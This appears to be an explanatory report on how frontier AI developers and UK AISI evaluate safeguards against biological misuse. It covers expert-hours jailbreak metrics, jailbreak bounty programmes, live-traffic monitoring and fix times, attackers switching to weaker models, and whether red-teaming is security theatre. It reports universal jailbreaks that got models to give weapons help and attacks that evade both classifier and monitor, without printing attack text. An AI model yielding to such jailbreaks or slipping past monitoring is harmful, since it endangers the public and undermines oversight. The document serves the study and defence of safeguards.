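*Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a 2026 report from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, recommends reporting on safeguards for each major deployment instead of once per model. For example, a single result wouldn't describe the safeguards on a model that is offered in a chat app with account monitoring, through a cloud company without that monitoring, and to vetted biologists with a looser classifier.

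OpenAI's biology bounty for GPT-5.5 covered the model only in the Codex desktop app, not in ChatGPT on the web or through the API, according to Failure First's *AI Safety Research Digest* (2026). If nobody won the prize, that would be weak evidence about the web and API versions unless they had the same safeguards as the app.

GovAI also wants developers to explain how they reassess their safeguards when new findings emerge, not only on a regular schedule. A serious jailbreak found the day after an annual review shouldn't go unexamined for a year. GovAI recommends reporting false refusals, tightening requirements as models become more useful for biology, and giving vetted researchers broader access with extra oversight. It acknowledges that today's evaluations focus mainly on the model and don't cover all the other layers, such as access controls and monitoring after release.

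### What expert hours measure

UK AISI often measures a safeguard by how long its experts need to find a strong universal jailbreak.

| Comparison | Shorter time | Longer time |
|---|---|---|
| Two systems released six months apart, on biology | 10 minutes | More than 7 hours |
| Two recent systems from different providers, on biology | 30 minutes | 5 hours |
| One system, on other misuse and on biology | 10 minutes | 5 hours |
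| A model with downloadable weights and a well-defended closed one | 20 minutes | 5 hours |

In the first comparison, the testers attacked the older system through a publicly known weakness and succeeded on 98% of requests. For the newer system, they had to invent a complex attack, which worked on 89%. This is progress, but as of December 2025, the institute had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. It later found one in GPT-5.5 in six hours.

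The institute expects that a novice would need far longer than its own experts. But in the toxin example, an attacker who could find such a jailbreak in seven hours would lose less than a day out of 270, and the assistant would then be nearly as useful as an unguarded one until the developer fixed the jailbreak. Raising the search time from ten minutes to seven hours therefore barely slows down people with the necessary skill. It still helps, because fewer people have that skill and a longer search gives the monitoring system more chances to detect the attempt.

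Once someone shares a jailbreak, a novice could also copy in minutes what took an expert seven hours to find.

Davies calls time "a pretty rough metric". The testers also gain experience, and by the end of 2025 the team had two years of it. A system that takes them five hours today might have taken them ten a year earlier.

A developer also cannot assume that its next model will resist attacks better because it is more capable. In data from a public contest, UK AISI found that general capability explained only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attack. The institute attributes the differences mostly to how much effort developers put into their defences.

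### Evidence that arrives after release

Once a model is public, far more people can look for weaknesses, but the developer learns what they find only if they report it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that in August 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with any concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. Both companies required researchers to join a bounty programme and sign a non-disclosure agreement to report jailbreaks involving weapons. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) excluded jailbreaks from any programmes they had for reporting security flaws.

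Reports can also go unanswered. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given clear instructions for building a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Google told researchers to use the feedback tools in its products, but these have no place to describe a method of attack, and Google doesn't promise to act on the feedback.

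A lack of public reports is weak evidence that a system is secure, because people who find jailbreaks may have signed a confidentiality agreement, given up on reporting them, or sold them to someone else. Jailbreaks that work on several companies' models are a particular problem, because the agreements don't clearly allow the finder to warn the other companies.

Anthropic's newer programme for cybersecurity jailbreaks in Fable 5 avoids some of these problems. Anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing an agreement, tell other affected developers, and publish after coordinating the timing, though Anthropic doesn't pay for submissions. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want similar programmes for other hazards, a public standard for severity and, eventually, an independent clearing house. Computer security has had a clearing house since 1988, and in July 2026 researchers from several American universities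 released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends it reports of AI flaws.

Monitoring live traffic can reveal attacks that nobody reports, but it misses any jailbreak that gets past both the classifier and the monitor. A fall in alerts could therefore mean that there are fewer attacks or that attacks have become better at evading detection. To tell which, a developer can have people read a sample of traffic that raised no alert, or run known attacks through the live system and count how many it catches.

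Developers then have to fix what they find. The hypothetical developer in the safety case retrains its models on new jailbreaks every 24 hours. In the Fable 5 case, Anthropic suspended the model on 12 June and restored access on 1 July with a new classifier. It now plans to start deploying preliminary fixes for the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it confirms their severity, and is setting up a team to monitor the main reporting channels around the clock.

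A fast fix helps less if detection is slow. If attackers use a jailbreak for 30 days before anyone reports it and the fix takes another four, they have 34 days to use it. Halving the repair time would save two days, while halving the detection time would save 15. Developers should publish both times, but usually only the repair time can be measured exactly, because the first use of a jailbreak may never be discovered.

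### What OpenAI and Google publish

In its recent reports, OpenAI describes testing as a continuing process. For GPT-5.6, it promised to keep running automated red-teaming after release and to reproduce, fix and retest each reported jailbreak. For Astra, it also used difficult requests drawn from real traffic and human red-teaming.

Some test results are hard to translate into risk. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol's cybersecurity safeguards block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of previous models. This doesn't mean harm fell tenfold, because some of the extra blocked activity was legitimate and the figure doesn't count harmful activity that still got through. Without its outer safeguards, Sol resisted adaptive jailbreaks about as well as its recent predecessors. With Astra, the model itself seems to have improved. It refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's tests of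 cybersecurity jailbreaks, compared with 59% for Sol.

OpenAI also forecasts how a new model will behave in ordinary use. Before releasing Sol, it took past conversations with GPT-5.5, had Sol write a new final answer to each, and used a program to label the new answers. It predicted, for example, that about 8.6 in every 100,000 answers would break its harassment policy. When OpenAI checked the method by simulating GPT-5.5 on that model's own past traffic, the typical estimate was within a factor of 1.2 of the true rate.

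This method is much closer to real use than a set of invented requests, but it is a poor way to find rare attackers. Harmful biology requests that make up one in ten million conversations probably wouldn't appear in a sample of 100,000. Old traffic also can't contain attacks that people have yet to design for the new model. The forecast is better suited to common problems like harassment than to the residual risk of weapons help.

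*AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* compares how developers justify their biology safeguards. It finds that OpenAI and especially Anthropic gave decent evidence of robustness, though not a complete safety case, while a Google DeepMind report contained almost no information about safeguards. Outsiders can't tell whether a model with undocumented safeguards is well defended. More recently, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI developers, gave all three companies a C+ for risk assessment in its summer 2026 index.

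### When attackers use another model

An attacker who can't get past one model's safeguards may switch to a weaker model with fewer safeguards, so the first model's safeguards may prevent less harm than they appear to. Suppose, in the toxin example, that a less capable model with no safeguards would let the same 100 people cause 400 deaths a year. Safeguards on the stronger assistant would then reduce expected deaths from 860 a year to 400, not to 130, because blocked attackers would switch. They would prevent 460 deaths a year instead of 730.

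The guarded assistant would also appear to add no risk, since attackers could already do more harm with the other model. Its developer could truthfully report this while 400 people a year were dying. Anthropic's severity scale likewise compares a jailbreak with the tools attackers already have. That is a sensible way to decide which jailbreak to fix first, but it doesn't measure the total danger.

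Attackers may also combine models, using the stronger one for steps that look harmless and the weaker one for the rest. Testers who attack one model at a time will miss this. Some services provide the weaker model themselves, as Anthropic does when it blocks a request to Fable 5, and OpenAI lets users of GPT-5.6 retry a blocked prompt on one of its weaker models. Tests of these services should include any help the weaker model gives.

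UK AISI doesn't expect safeguards to keep dangerous capabilities away from everyone indefinitely. The cost of building a model with a given level of ability has fallen quickly, and anyone who can download a model's weights can cheaply remove its trained refusals. In late 2025, the institute estimated that models with downloadable weights were four to eight months behind closed models. On this view, strong safeguards on the best models delay wider access to dangerous capabilities, which helps only if people use the time to develop vaccines, fix software and make new rules.

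### Is red-teaming security theatre?

*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer and others, 2024) asks in its full title whether red-teaming is a "silver bullet or security theater". Security theatre means visible precautions that reassure people without making them much safer. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* raises a similar worry, since the field has no agreed scope, structure or standard for success. It argues that testing becomes "performative" unless an organisation tracks what testers find, fixes the important problems and checks that the fixes work.

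The criticism is fair when a developer publishes the number of hours spent on testing but not the testers' instructions, access or results. Many of those hours may have gone into attacking an older version of the classifier, as happened with Constitutional Classifiers.

But red-teaming has also found serious flaws that developers then fixed. Anthropic's first bounty exposed a bug in the software around its classifier, and UK AISI's testers found universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6, which OpenAI then blocked before release. Neither exercise could show that no other flaws remained, so the evidence that red-teaming finds flaws is much stronger than the evidence that it can certify safety.

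We can tell the two apart by asking what result would have stopped the release. In the safety case by Clymer and colleagues, the developer sets a limit in advance and can't deploy a model that exceeds it. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 even though UK AISI expected further testing to find more universal jailbreaks. That may have been reasonable, given the other layers of protection. Outsiders could judge such decisions better if developers said before testing which findings would delay a launch.
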